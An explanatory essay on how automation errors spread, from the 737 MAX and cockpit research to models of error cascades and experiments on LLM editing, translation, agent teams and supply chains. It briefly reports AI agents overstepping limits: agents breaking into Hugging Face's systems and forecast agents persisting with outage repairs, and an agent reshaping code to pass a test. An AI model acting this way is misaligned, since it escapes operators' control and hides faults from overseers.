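Dekker and Woods (2024) describe the most dangerous form of this problem in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*. Automation is strong if it has the authority to act by itself, and silent if people can't easily see what it is doing or will do next. It is wrong when its model of the world doesn't match the actual world, so it takes an action that would be correct in a different situation. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about such "literal-minded" machines in 1950.

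Their main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS to push the nose down if it rose too far. The software relied on a single sensor, so a false reading made it respond to a steep climb that wasn't happening. Boeing had designed MCAS's commands to be twice as strong as the pilots', and the software could push the nose down for ten seconds, pause for five, and repeat for as long as the false reading lasted.

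The first crew didn't know that MCAS existed. The second crew had a procedure for stopping it, but the aircraft was soon diving too fast for them to recover with the manual trim wheel. They had to switch the electric trim back on, which also reactivated MCAS.

Some people said afterwards that the automation hadn't failed, but Dekker and Woods reply that this is true only if the automated system excludes the sensor, the alerts and the pilots' means of intervening. The case also fits Ding's argument about known flaws, since a Boeing representative had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

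### Several automated systems at once

An airliner has many automated systems, and their interactions can confuse the crew. In the December 2025 talk *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) summarised a reanalysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. Rayo's team traced what the automation did in each case, and how mismatches between the crew, the machines and the actual situation developed and ended.

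Rayo and colleagues found that one automated system can hide another's wrong settings, or compensate for its faults until the aircraft is even harder for the crew to recover. Some systems overrode crews who were trying to fix the problem. Connections between systems spread faults that would otherwise have stayed isolated, and sometimes turned backups into a single point of failure without anyone realising. Safety systems delayed the diagnosis when they missed a fault, and their false alerts could prompt crews to do the wrong thing.

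The reanalysis also covers how automation helped and describes flight crews as central to resolving problems, which they did by reconfiguring the automated systems. This was often difficult because crews couldn't always tell which system had authority over what, and faults in the automation could speed up events just when the crew needed time.

These findings show what can happen but not how often, because Rayo and colleagues chose abnormal flights and Woods doesn't report in his summary how many of the eighteen showed each pattern.

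Woods expects similar trouble with AI agents. People are giving more authority to more capable software, so its mistakes will have larger consequences. He thinks the main difficulty will be coordination among several agents and several people, because modern systems consist of many connected parts. He recommends diagrams that show what each agent will do next, and tests of how well agents and people work together during disruptions. His warning about agents rests largely on analogy, since his evidence comes mainly from aviation and from cloud outages, such as the one at Amazon Web Services on 20 October 2025.

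### Hidden modes, fluent errors, updates and late handovers

The same mechanisms could appear in an office that uses a language model or an agent. The following example of a mode error is inferred from cockpits, not observed. A buyer tells an AI purchasing agent to "sort out the late order", expecting a draft email for approval, but a colleague has since given the agent permission to send emails and place orders, so it places a second order. A mode could also change without anyone choosing it, if the software cuts off long letters or switches to a cheaper model at busy times.

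*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* lists what pilots should be able to learn from an autopilot's interface, including its current state and targets, its limitations, whether its data are valid and how to intervene. An AI tool's text box usually shows very little of this, so even a mode display like the one pilots easily missed would be an improvement.

The argument about fluent errors is better supported, because hallucinations do usually read like correct answers, whereas Bainbridge wanted systems to fail obviously. A clerk reading a smudged letter might write "12?" or phone the supplier, but the tool may simply write "12 days". If offices resemble cockpits, we can infer that staff will discover such errors from their consequences, not from the text. That might take minutes in a cockpit but weeks in purchasing. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's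 output without checking it, would make the delay longer.

Updating an AI tool could make what staff have learned about its errors out of date. Pilots developed their own cautions and workarounds for awkward automation, and this expertise prevented many accidents. Purchasing clerks might similarly learn that their tool misreads handwritten dates. Suppose the supplier then replaces the model with one that makes fewer mistakes overall and reads those dates correctly, but treats "15 working days" as 15 calendar days. The clerks keep checking the handwriting and miss the new error. New software on the 737 MAX changed how a familiar aircraft behaved without its pilots' knowledge, but applying that case to language model updates is an analogy.

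Late handover has also been observed in aircraft but is only inferred in AI workflows. For example, an agent that can't read part of a price list might fill the gaps from last year's list. The summaries would look complete, and for a while the prices might be nearly right. If the supplier then changed all its part numbers, the agent could no longer match anything and would pass the whole account to a buyer, who would have to deal with the new numbers and also find out which of the old prices were guesses.

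### Agents that try to repair an outage

Software companies have engineers on call to respond when a service breaks down. Boris Tane argues that AI agents should respond first and call a person only when they can't solve the problem, and he has started a company based on this idea. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (August 2026), Hochstein predicted how this could go wrong.

He expects agents to fix many outages. To do so, they will need permission to change running systems without asking. Eventually an outage will be too complex for them, and he worries that they will try to fix it rather than hand it over, make it worse, and involve people only after several failed attempts. The engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, possibly while the agents were still making changes.

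This is a forecast. Hochstein bases it partly on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident shows that agents can pursue a task in ways their operators didn't expect, but the agents in this case weren't trying to repair an outage.

The cockpit research makes the forecast more plausible. Woods and Sarter describe an "escalation principle", which says that monitoring and communicating take more work as a situation gets worse. Automation that is awkward to direct therefore adds the most work when people are busiest. Bainbridge's argument also applies, because engineers whose agents handle every routine outage would get little practice before a hard one.

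A reader of Hochstein's post replied that fast agents might also save some situations that people couldn't, and asked whether the remaining failures would then be worse. Suppose agents fix 99 out of 100 outages in five minutes each, where engineers would have needed an hour each. That saves about 91 hours, so total downtime falls sharply even if the agents add ten hours to the remaining outage. But for a hospital or a bank, one very long outage may do more damage than 99 short ones, so less total downtime doesn't necessarily make the change worthwhile.

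### Differences between a cockpit and an office

Pilots train for years, practise regularly in simulators and use equipment that regulators have certified. Transport Canada's *Common problems and essential questions for automation in aviation* gives manufacturers and operators detailed questions for design, certification and training, including which failures an automated system can detect. A firm can start using an AI summarising tool without anything comparable. If trained pilots still lose track of certified automation, untrained staff with an unfamiliar tool could well do worse.

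Some evidence suggests that the pattern also occurs outside aviation. Woods and Sarter saw it among doctors using computer systems in critical care, and a National Academies report noted similar effects of automation in ground transport, process control and shipping. In 2018, FM magazine's *Business automation lessons from the aviation industry* extended the argument to managers who no longer understand their firm's processes in detail, but it drew a comparison rather than studying firms. Most of the people in the other research were trained operators of specialised equipment, unlike someone reading an AI summary between meetings.

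Autopilots and language models are hard to monitor for different reasons. An autopilot has a limited number of modes, and a pilot can in principle learn what each one does. Nobody, however, can give a clerk a complete list of the conditions under which a language model will misread a letter. But a clerk can often check an answer against the original document, which is easier than working out what an autopilot will do next during a descent.

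The biggest advantage an office has over a cockpit is more time to respond when automation fails. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, but noted that this doesn't work for an aircraft in the air. A purchasing department can usually switch off its agent and place orders by hand for a day, if someone notices the problem and still knows how to do the work.

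## Simple models of how far an error spreads

An office has more time than a cockpit, but how much this helps depends on quantities such as the number of records a tool handles before someone notices a fault. Four simple models, with invented inputs for the purchasing workflow, show how these quantities interact, but they can't predict what would happen in a real firm. Days in the models are working days.

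### Exposure

Suppose several suppliers change the format of their letters, and the AI tool starts to get 1% of its summaries wrong. The number of wrong summaries it releases before the firm stops it is

*E* = *v* × *e* × (*d* + *s*)

Here *E* is the exposure, *v* the output rate (2,000 summaries a day), *e* the error rate (1%), *d* the detection delay and *s* the time staff then need to stop the tool. If *d* is 12 days and *s* is 2, the tool releases 2,000 × 0.01 × 14 = 280 wrong summaries.

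A clerk who summarised 40 letters a day with the same error rate would release five or six faulty summaries in that time. To keep the tool's exposure that low, the firm would have to find and stop the fault within 0.28 working days, or a little over two hours.

If the firm doubles the tool's speed and changes nothing else, the exposure doubles to 560. It stays at 280 only if the 14 days shrink to 7 or the error rate halves. Halving the detection delay from 12 days to 6 reduces the exposure only to 320 (4,000 × 0.01 × 8), because staff still need two days to stop the tool.

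### Chains

The exposure formula treats the AI tool as a single step, but an agent may take *n* steps to turn a letter into an order. If each step is right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and none repairs an earlier mistake, the chance of an order without any error is *p*ⁿ. With 20 steps, that is about 82% if *p* is 0.99, and about 36% if *p* is 0.95.

Wang, Wen and colleagues note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that even if each step has a 0.99 chance of success, the chance that every step succeeds falls below one half at 69 steps, but they treat the formula only as a baseline. In 2023 the AI researcher Yann LeCun applied the same reasoning to every word-like unit of text a language model writes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replies that the formula fits well only when errors are independent, which they aren't when a model keeps rereading its own output.

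Real chains can do better because later steps correct earlier ones. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive. These inputs are illustrative too, but the results suggest that a firm may gain more from better recovery than from a slightly more accurate tool.

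Correlated errors can affect fewer orders. If the 20 steps, each 99% accurate, always failed together, 99% of orders would be free of errors, because all the errors would fall in the same few orders. Correlation is harmful when a check shares the weakness of the step it checks. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the errors at each step. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and 98% of orders are right. If the checker misreads the same letters as the tool and catches only 10% of the errors, 83% of orders are right, which is hardly better than with no checker.

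A chain can also do worse than the formula predicts if the firm measured *p* on clean inputs, because errors may make later steps less reliable. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of the difference.

It is hard to tell whether the chance of failure changes during a task. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a continuous version of the formula, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need for the task. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord later concluded that the chance of failure probably declines during a task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that success rates across many tasks can't support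 that conclusion either.

The failure rate can fall from step to step simply because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent never makes an error on half of the letters and has a 10% chance of an error at each step on the other half. The failure rate is 5% at the first step. By the 20th step, most of the hard letters have already failed, so the rate among letters that are still error-free is about 1%, even though the chance of an error hasn't changed for either kind of letter. Repeated runs of the same task give more information, but Zhao's results from such runs rest on assumptions that the data can't verify.

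### Spread

The chain formula follows one order at a time, but several documents may use the same wrong summary. Let *k* be the fan-out, the number of later uses of one output, and *a* the pass-through rate, the share of those uses that take over an error uncorrected. The spread factor is

*R* = *k* × *a*

In the purchasing workflow, each delivery time feeds the weekly report, the reorder level and the production plan, so *k* is 3. If an error carries over into half of these uses, *R* is 1.5, and the original 280 errors lead to 420 new ones. If each of those feeds three later uses and errors carry over at the same rate, the next round adds 630.

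At a pass-through rate of 0.25, *R* is 0.75. The 280 errors lead to 210 more, then about 158, then about 118. The total, including the originals, approaches 280 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 1,120.

The threshold is 1 because at that value each error produces exactly one error in the next round. Below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the total stays below *E* ÷ (1 − *R*). At 1, every round adds another 280. Above 1, the rounds keep growing. With a fan-out of 3, a pass-through rate of one third puts the workflow at the threshold.

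| Spread factor | Total errors after 2 further rounds | After 10 further rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 490 | 560 | 560 |
| 0.75 | 650 | 1,070 | 1,120 |
| 0.9 | 760 | 1,920 | 2,800 |
| 0.99 | 830 | 2,930 | 28,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,330 | 47,900 | no limit |

The threshold hardly matters in a short workflow, because after two rounds a factor of 1.5 has produced only about twice as many errors as a factor of 0.75. A real firm would run out of documents long before the last column became relevant, so the model describes an error's early growth better than its final reach.

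Mathematicians call this a branching process, and researchers also use it for epidemics and power cuts. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) applies it to electricity grids, where each outage causes fewer than one further outage on average, so blackouts eventually stop. According to the paper, the model contains none of the physics of a grid but can predict the total number of outages once validated.

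*R* is an average, so how far a single error spreads also depends on chance. With a fan-out of 3 and a pass-through rate of 0.5, an error still has a 24% chance of dying out, because people may happen to correct every copy. At a pass-through rate of 0.35, which gives an *R* of 1.05, the chance is 86%. The same error could therefore die out at one firm and spread widely at another with an identical workflow. According to *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai* (2020), cascade sizes follow a power law exactly at the threshold, with many small cascades and a few very large ones.

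#### Uneven fan-out

Average fan-out can mislead when some documents have far more uses than others. For example, if nine documents each feed one other document and a master price list feeds 21, the average is 3. But if half of all copied figures go into the price list, a newly copied error lands in a document that feeds 11 others on average. At a pass-through rate of 0.25, the spread factor is then 2.75, not the 0.75 that the simple average gives.

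Russo (2026), in *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, found this pattern in records of 33,105 code changes written by AI agents. Russo linked two changes if they were open at the same time and modified the same file, so a fault in one could spread to the other. A change picked at random had about 2.6 links on average, but a change reached by following a link had about 108 besides the one followed. In a random network where each change had the same number of links as in the records, faults would keep spreading even if they crossed only 1% of the links.

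That figure pools 2,731 separate repositories, so it doesn't describe any one of them. But 13 repositories, which contained 42.5% of the changes, had thresholds below 5%. Russo counted the links but had no data on how often faults cross them, so this is evidence that faults had opportunities to spread, not that they actually cascaded.

Russo also explains why correcting the original error may not be enough. In a hypothetical example, an agent writes new code that fails its test because an existing function is faulty. The agent changes the new code to match the faulty function, so fixing the function later leaves the new code wrong.

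#### Other models of cascades

The branching model assumes that one wrong source is enough to pass on an error. In a model by the sociologist Duncan Watts, a member of a network changes only when a large enough share of its neighbours have changed. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, reports that in simple networks large cascades are possible only if this share is below one divided by the average number of neighbours. More connections can therefore make a cascade less likely. For example, a buyer might believe a surprising delivery time if at least 30% of their sources give it. One wrong source would then convince a buyer with two sources but not a buyer with four. The buyer with four sources would be convinced, though, if all four had copied the same wrong AI summary.

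*Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) points out that passing the threshold for a large cascade makes extensive spread possible but does not determine how likely it is or how large it will be.

Staff may also correct errors after accepting them. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of correction in a model of AI agents that reuse one another's messages. In this model, a false claim starts to spread if the chance of passing it on, multiplied by a measure of how well connected the agents are, exceeds the rate at which agents drop it. The model's curves closely matched the average results of test runs in several network layouts. However, Xie and colleagues had fitted the model to those runs, so the match doesn't show that it could have predicted them.

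### Review queues

A firm could lower the pass-through rate by having people review doubtful outputs, but this only works if they can keep up. Suppose software flags *g* = 60 summaries a day and the buyers can check *m* = 50. After *T* days, the backlog *B* and the wait *W* for a newly flagged summary are

*B* = (*g* − *m*) × *T*

*W* = *B* ÷ *m*

After 20 days, 200 summaries are waiting, and a new one will wait four days. The second formula applies Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) uses the same relationships in a design for reviewing AI output, and shows that the backlog grows without limit if the average load exceeds capacity. To prevent this, it caps the work that enters the queue. In the purchasing workflow, a cap of 50 would keep the wait short, but the firm would need another way to handle the remaining ten summaries a day.

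The queue also lengthens the detection delay in the exposure model. If a new fault begins on day 20 and the buyers can discover it only through a flagged summary, they find it four days later. The delay grows from 14 days to 18, and the exposure rises from 280 to 360.

Doubling the tool's speed now does much more damage. The software flags 120 summaries a day, so after 20 days the backlog is 1,400 and the wait is 28 days. The exposure is 4,000 × 0.01 × (14 + 28) = 1,680 errors, almost five times as many as at the original speed, before any of them has spread. With a spread factor of 0.75, the eventual total would be 6,720.

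Waits can be long even when reviewers have enough capacity on average, because work arrives irregularly and some items take longer than others. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that handles tasks either by hand or by reviewing AI drafts. In the model, the average wait is proportional to ρ ÷ (1 − ρ), where ρ is the load divided by capacity. That ratio is 4 at 80% of capacity, 9 at 90% and 49 at 98%, so waits grow most when a firm removes its last bit of slack.

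Their more surprising result is that AI can reduce the average work per task and still lengthen the queue. Suppose a clerk receives a letter every 24 minutes on average, at random times, and always takes 12 minutes to summarise it. The average wait is 6 minutes. If AI drafts the summaries, the clerk can review each one in 4 minutes, but 2% contain an error that the clerk misses and that takes another 3 hours to fix. The average work per letter falls to 7.6 minutes, but the average wait rises to 21 minutes, because each long repair delays the letters behind it.

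Bartolucci and Vivo also conclude that busy reviewers would rationally check fewer drafts, because each check delays all other waiting work. In the spread model, fewer checks raise the pass-through rate just as exposure grows. Their paper is theoretical, so testing whether real reviewers behave this way would require records of actual workloads.

### Measuring the inputs

A firm could estimate most of the inputs, though some much more easily than others.

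| Input | Possible measurement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Output rate | The tool's log | Very little |
| Error rate | A random sample of summaries, compared with the letters | At 1%, a sample of 1,000 contains only about ten errors |
| Detection delay | Dates on which known errors began and came to light | Leaves out errors that nobody has found |
| Time to stop | A drill | The person in charge may be away during a real fault |
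| Fan-out | Provenance records and database logs | Misses figures that people copied by hand |
| Pass-through rate | Planted errors, or tracing of known ones | Staff who expect a test may check more carefully |
| Review load and capacity | The review system's log | Reviewers may seem to have more capacity when they hurry |

The pass-through rate is probably the hardest to measure, but there has been some progress. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared normal runs of AI agents with runs into which they had introduced errors. They measured how each agent responded and combined the responses to predict the effect on the whole system. They then ranked different set-ups by how strongly they were predicted to respond. The correlation with the actual rankings averaged 0.84, against 0.47 for a method that didn't model the individual agents. This could help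 a firm choose between two workflows, but it doesn't predict how many errors to expect, and the study covered AI agents rather than clerks using spreadsheets.

### Forecasts near the threshold

A rough estimate of *R* is good enough when *R* is far below the threshold. If *R* is 0.51 rather than 0.5, the eventual total is about 2% higher. But if *R* is 0.96 rather than 0.95, the total is 25% higher, and if *R* is above 1, the total has no limit in the model.

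Suppose the firm traces 100 later uses of wrong summaries and finds that 32 repeated the error. With a fan-out of 3, its best estimate of *R* is 0.96, which gives an eventual total of 7,000 errors. But the usual 95% range for the pass-through rate runs from about 23% to 41%, so *R* could be from 0.69 to 1.23. At the low end, the total would be about 900. At the high end, the errors would keep multiplying. To measure *R* to within 0.04, the firm would have to trace about 4,700 uses. By the time it finished, someone might have updated the tool or changed the workflow.

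A firm can't quickly tell from the growing number of errors whether they will die out or keep spreading. If 300 errors spread with a factor of 0.95, the total after two rounds is 856. If 260 errors spread with a factor of 1.05, it is 820. A firm that doesn't know exactly how many errors it started with couldn't tell these cases apart. *A new threshold reveals the uncertainty about the effect of school opening* (2021) shows the same problem for COVID-19, with simulated outbreaks on either side of the threshold that look almost identical. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, found that a slowdown in new infections in Spain didn't show when the epidemic would peak, or whether the lockdown was strict enough to end its growth.

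Even perfect measurement wouldn't remove all the uncertainty about how far an error will spread. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) simulated how posts spread on Twitter, with the spread factor and starting point of each cascade known exactly. At realistic values, which were far below the threshold, this information could explain at most 93% of the variation in cascade size, and the rest was chance.

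*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that regulators facing such systems may have to act on incomplete information. Where harm spreads exponentially, the harm from delay multiplies, while the downsides of acting early often only add up. The spread model supports this argument above the threshold. At a factor of 1.5, for example, the fifth round alone adds more than 2,000 errors. Below the threshold, waiting does much less harm.

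A firm often won't know which side it is on. Ordering by hand for a few days costs about the same either way, so the firm has some reason to stop the tool early, though it will sometimes spend that money because of a false alarm.

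## Experiments on chains of AI steps

Researchers test whether later steps repair an error by feeding the output of one AI step into the next and comparing the end of the chain with its start. They have tried this with repeated editing, repeated translation, teams of agents and simulated supply chains. Errors shrink in some experiments and grow in others, which seems to depend largely on what the later steps can check their input against.

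### Repeated editing

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested what happens to a document when a language model edits it many times. They gathered real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and computer code. For each document they wrote five to ten editing tasks, each paired with an instruction that reverses it. For example, the model splits a non-profit organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so the researchers didn't have to write a correct answer for each task.

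Each field has a program that scores how much of the original remains, from 0 to 100. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't lower it.

Each run had ten round trips, or 20 edits. The model began every edit in a new session, with the current version of the document and some irrelevant files, but without the original or any record of earlier edits. The table gives the average scores of six of the 19 models. A "large loss" is a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip.

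| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |

On average, the best three models lost about 25% of the content, and all 19 models lost about 50%. Python code was the only field in which most models kept at least 98% of the document. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept that much in 11 of the 52 fields.

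In most runs, a model completed several round trips with almost no damage and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in one, even though the average scores declined slowly. These large losses made up at least 80% of the total loss for every model. A user who finds the first few edits perfect has therefore learned rather little about the twentieth. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly the same score after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

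The kind of damage also varied by model. With the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, missing content made up more than 70% of the loss. With the two Claude models it made up about a quarter, and the rest was content that was present but wrong. Someone might notice that a ledger has shrunk by half but miss a few wrong amounts in a ledger with the right number of lines.

Later edits repaired little of this loss. GPT 5.4's drops totaled 32.7 points per run on average, but its final loss was 28.5, so later edits recovered about 4 points, or an eighth of the total. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered a similar share. This isn't surprising, because a model that was never given the original ledger can't distinguish wrong amounts from right ones. In the worst round trips, earlier errors also made about 8% of the edits impossible by removing or garbling the material the instructions referred to.

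Even so, the scores fell more slowly than the simple formula for chains predicts. If GPT 5.4 had lost the same share in every round trip as it did in the first, about 56% of the content would have survived, instead of 71.5%. This is probably partly because most documents had fewer than ten tasks, so the tasks repeated. In a side experiment on a smaller set of documents, GPT 5.4 kept 87% of the content when it did one task ten times and 67% when the tasks varied. An office that makes 20 different requests might therefore lose more content than the table shows.

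Laban and colleagues also tried to find out what makes the damage worse:

- **Length.** GPT 5.4 kept 91% of documents of 1,000 tokens (word fragments, so roughly 750 words) and 60% of documents ten times as long.
- **Irrelevant files.** Taking them away raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two edits, but by 6.3 points after 20.
- **Tools.** Four models that could write files and run code scored about 6 points lower on average than the same models without tools. The set-up was basic, and a better one might reverse this.
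- **More edits.** After 100 edits GPT 5.4 was below 60% and still falling, though more slowly.

These scores describe models from early 2026 or before, and such scores go out of date fast. The versions of GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 in the table are 16 months apart, and the final score rose from 14.7 for the older model to 71.5 for the newer one. Models newer than those in the table presumably lose less.

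### One figure through a hundred translations

The editing experiment measures how much has changed but shows little of how. An older study shows a single error more clearly. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate short English texts into another language and back, 100 times in a row. They used small models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion), so the speed of the decline is out of date.

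One of their texts is a news item. In the original, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama translated the item into Thai and back.

After two rounds, the slabs have become a single stone slab, the car is only damaged, and its value is "up to" £50,000. Most readers would let such changes pass, although "up to 21 days" and "21 days" are different promises from a supplier.

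After ten rounds, the text no longer mentions the driver, and the fine has gone to a bus. The pounds have become dollars. More importantly, the fine is now 50,000, and the value of the car is missing.

By round 50, the bus receives $50,000 in compensation because a rock has hit it, and there has also been an explosion. By round 100, the bus has become a small car, and the compensation is still $50,000.

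The figure of 50,000 stayed in the text through all 100 rounds, but its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to a payment. Anyone who checked the final text by looking for "50,000" in the original would have found it. The later changes also fit the earlier ones. Once a bus has "received" a sum of money, a fine can easily become compensation, which implies a victim. That may be why the rock ends up hitting the bus instead of falling off it. Each version makes some sense by itself, and the model translating it had nothing else to go on, so by round ten even a careful translation could not have restored the driver.

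Mohamed and colleagues ran this test on 150 texts from each of three collections. They measured accuracy by splitting each text into individual claims and having another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check them against the original. On the news items, accuracy fell four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. Giving some of the translations to a second model didn't help much. With French, the mixed chain did slightly worse than either model alone, and with Thai it scored between them. A second model makes different mistakes, and it can't correct the first model's if it sees only the latest version.

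### Teams of agents

Agents that work as a team can look at one another's results, so they might catch errors that a chain of translations would pass on. Whether they do depends partly on how the team is organised.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead agent hands out the work and checks what comes back. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other. A hybrid team has a lead agent, but the other agents can also exchange messages. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from 2025, on six sets of tasks that included financial analysis, web research and software repair. All arrangements had the same tools and computing budget.

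The study's most striking figures are that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. It would be easy to read this as 17 times as many wrong answers, but that isn't what the numbers mean. They are estimates, from the agents' logs, of how much extra work came from failures between agents. The effect on the final results was far smaller:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent |
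|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 |

On average, independent agents failed 18% more often than a single agent, and the other teams did about as well as a single agent. The amplification figures didn't significantly predict success once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams.

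The averages hide large differences between tasks. In financial analysis, a single agent got 35% of the tasks right and a centralised team 63%. In planning how to craft objects in the game Minecraft, the single agent got 57%, the centralised team 28% and independent agents 17%. Agents can split a question about a merger into parts, such as regulation, company filings and operations, and research them at the same time. Crafting a wall takes three moves that must happen in order. One agent made the moves itself, while a team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, and used much of its budget on messages. The team's lower score seems to come mostly from wasted effort and less from the spread of errors.

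Lead agents that checked the work caught some kinds of error better than others. Agents working alone left out facts they had already established in 16% to 25% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 8% for centralised teams. A wrong delivery time is more like an error that builds up in a calculation. Centralised teams reduced those errors less, from 21–24% to 18%, and in hybrid teams they rose to 26%.

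Xie and colleagues, whose model of spreading claims was described with the simple models, found that small inaccuracies in agents' messages could grow over several rounds into a false consensus. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines which errors follow which in debates between agents. After agents had settled on an answer too early, they later ignored a correction in 16.5% of cases, against about 10% in comparable debates without the early agreement. They ignored the result of a tool, such as a search or a calculation, in 11.6% of cases, against about 4%. Agents that had ignored a tool result were also more likely to then agree too early, doing so 71% of the time, against about 52%.

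A hard question could produce both errors, so these figures don't prove that one causes the other. Early agreement could still well cause the other error if agents count copied answers as separate evidence, as the buyer did with four sources that had all copied one AI summary. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* also reports that premature consensus is hard to predict. A language model asked to predict it one round ahead did little better than chance.

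There is also good evidence that errors can decrease along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers along chains of three agents, each of which refined the previous agent's text. The hallucination score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, a drop of about 36%. This result shows that an error's chance of survival is not always high.

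The same chains lost a little factual consistency and quality at each handover, which is odd if hallucinations were disappearing. Later agents may have removed or softened doubtful claims and lost some correct details in the process. A model can detect some false statements from its training, such as a famous person's birth being placed in the wrong century, but its training doesn't cover how long one supplier takes to deliver a part. A chain that corrects errors in general knowledge might therefore still pass on the invented manufacturer's 12-day figure.

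### Supply chains run by agents

The last group of experiments is about decisions, where an error can grow even if every agent reads its input correctly. Researchers use the Beer Game, a management exercise from the 1960s in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next one up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players can't talk, and goods usually take two weeks to arrive. Players pay to hold stock and pay a penalty for orders they can't fill.

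A made-up example shows why this goes wrong so easily. Suppose customers have been buying 100 crates a week, and every player keeps two weeks' worth of orders in stock, or 200 crates. One week customers buy 110. The retailer replaces the 110 and adds 20 to bring its stock up to 220, so it orders 130. The wholesaler replaces those 130 and adds 60 to bring its stock up to 260, so it orders 190. By the same rule the distributor orders 370, and the factory brews 910. A ten-crate rise in customer demand has led the factory to brew about nine times its usual amount. When demand goes back to 100, everyone has too much beer and stops ordering.

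Economists call this the bullwhip effect. Each player in the example did its arithmetic correctly but treated an inflated order as real demand because it could not tell the difference.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to AI agents and compared them with more than 100 students who had played in teams under the same conditions. Without information sharing, many older models had costs around ten times those of the students. Two models, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-0528, broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

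Newer models did far better. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini reduced costs by 70%. The best was Qwen-3 4B, a small model that reasons step by step before it answers. With good instructions, shared data and limits on what it could order, its average costs over 30 games were as much as 80% lower than the students'. That is an impressive result, but it came from the whole set-up, not from agents left to themselves.

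The agents' results were less reassuring for individual runs, which a firm can't predict from average costs. Long and colleagues played the same game repeatedly with the same customer demand, and the orders still varied between runs. Retailers' orders were fairly stable, wholesalers' varied more, and distributors' and factories' varied more still. The variation also grew over time, because a slightly different order in an early week changes the stocks and backlogs that every later decision starts from. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip because the swings come from the agents, not from customers.

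Asking the model several times and combining the answers, which is meant to cancel out random slips, didn't remove the problem. This suggests that the agents were reasoning badly about orders and delays, and were not merely inconsistent. The difficulty is the same as with correlated errors, since ten answers from a model that forgets about beer already on its way will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

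When four agents play together, it is also hard to tell how much one of them contributed. *EnterpriseBench* (2026) isolates one agent's contribution by having AI run only the retailer, while the other three roles follow fixed equations and customer demand jumps from 100 units to 400 in the second week. Any difference in results between two models must then come from the retailer's decisions.

### When later steps correct an error

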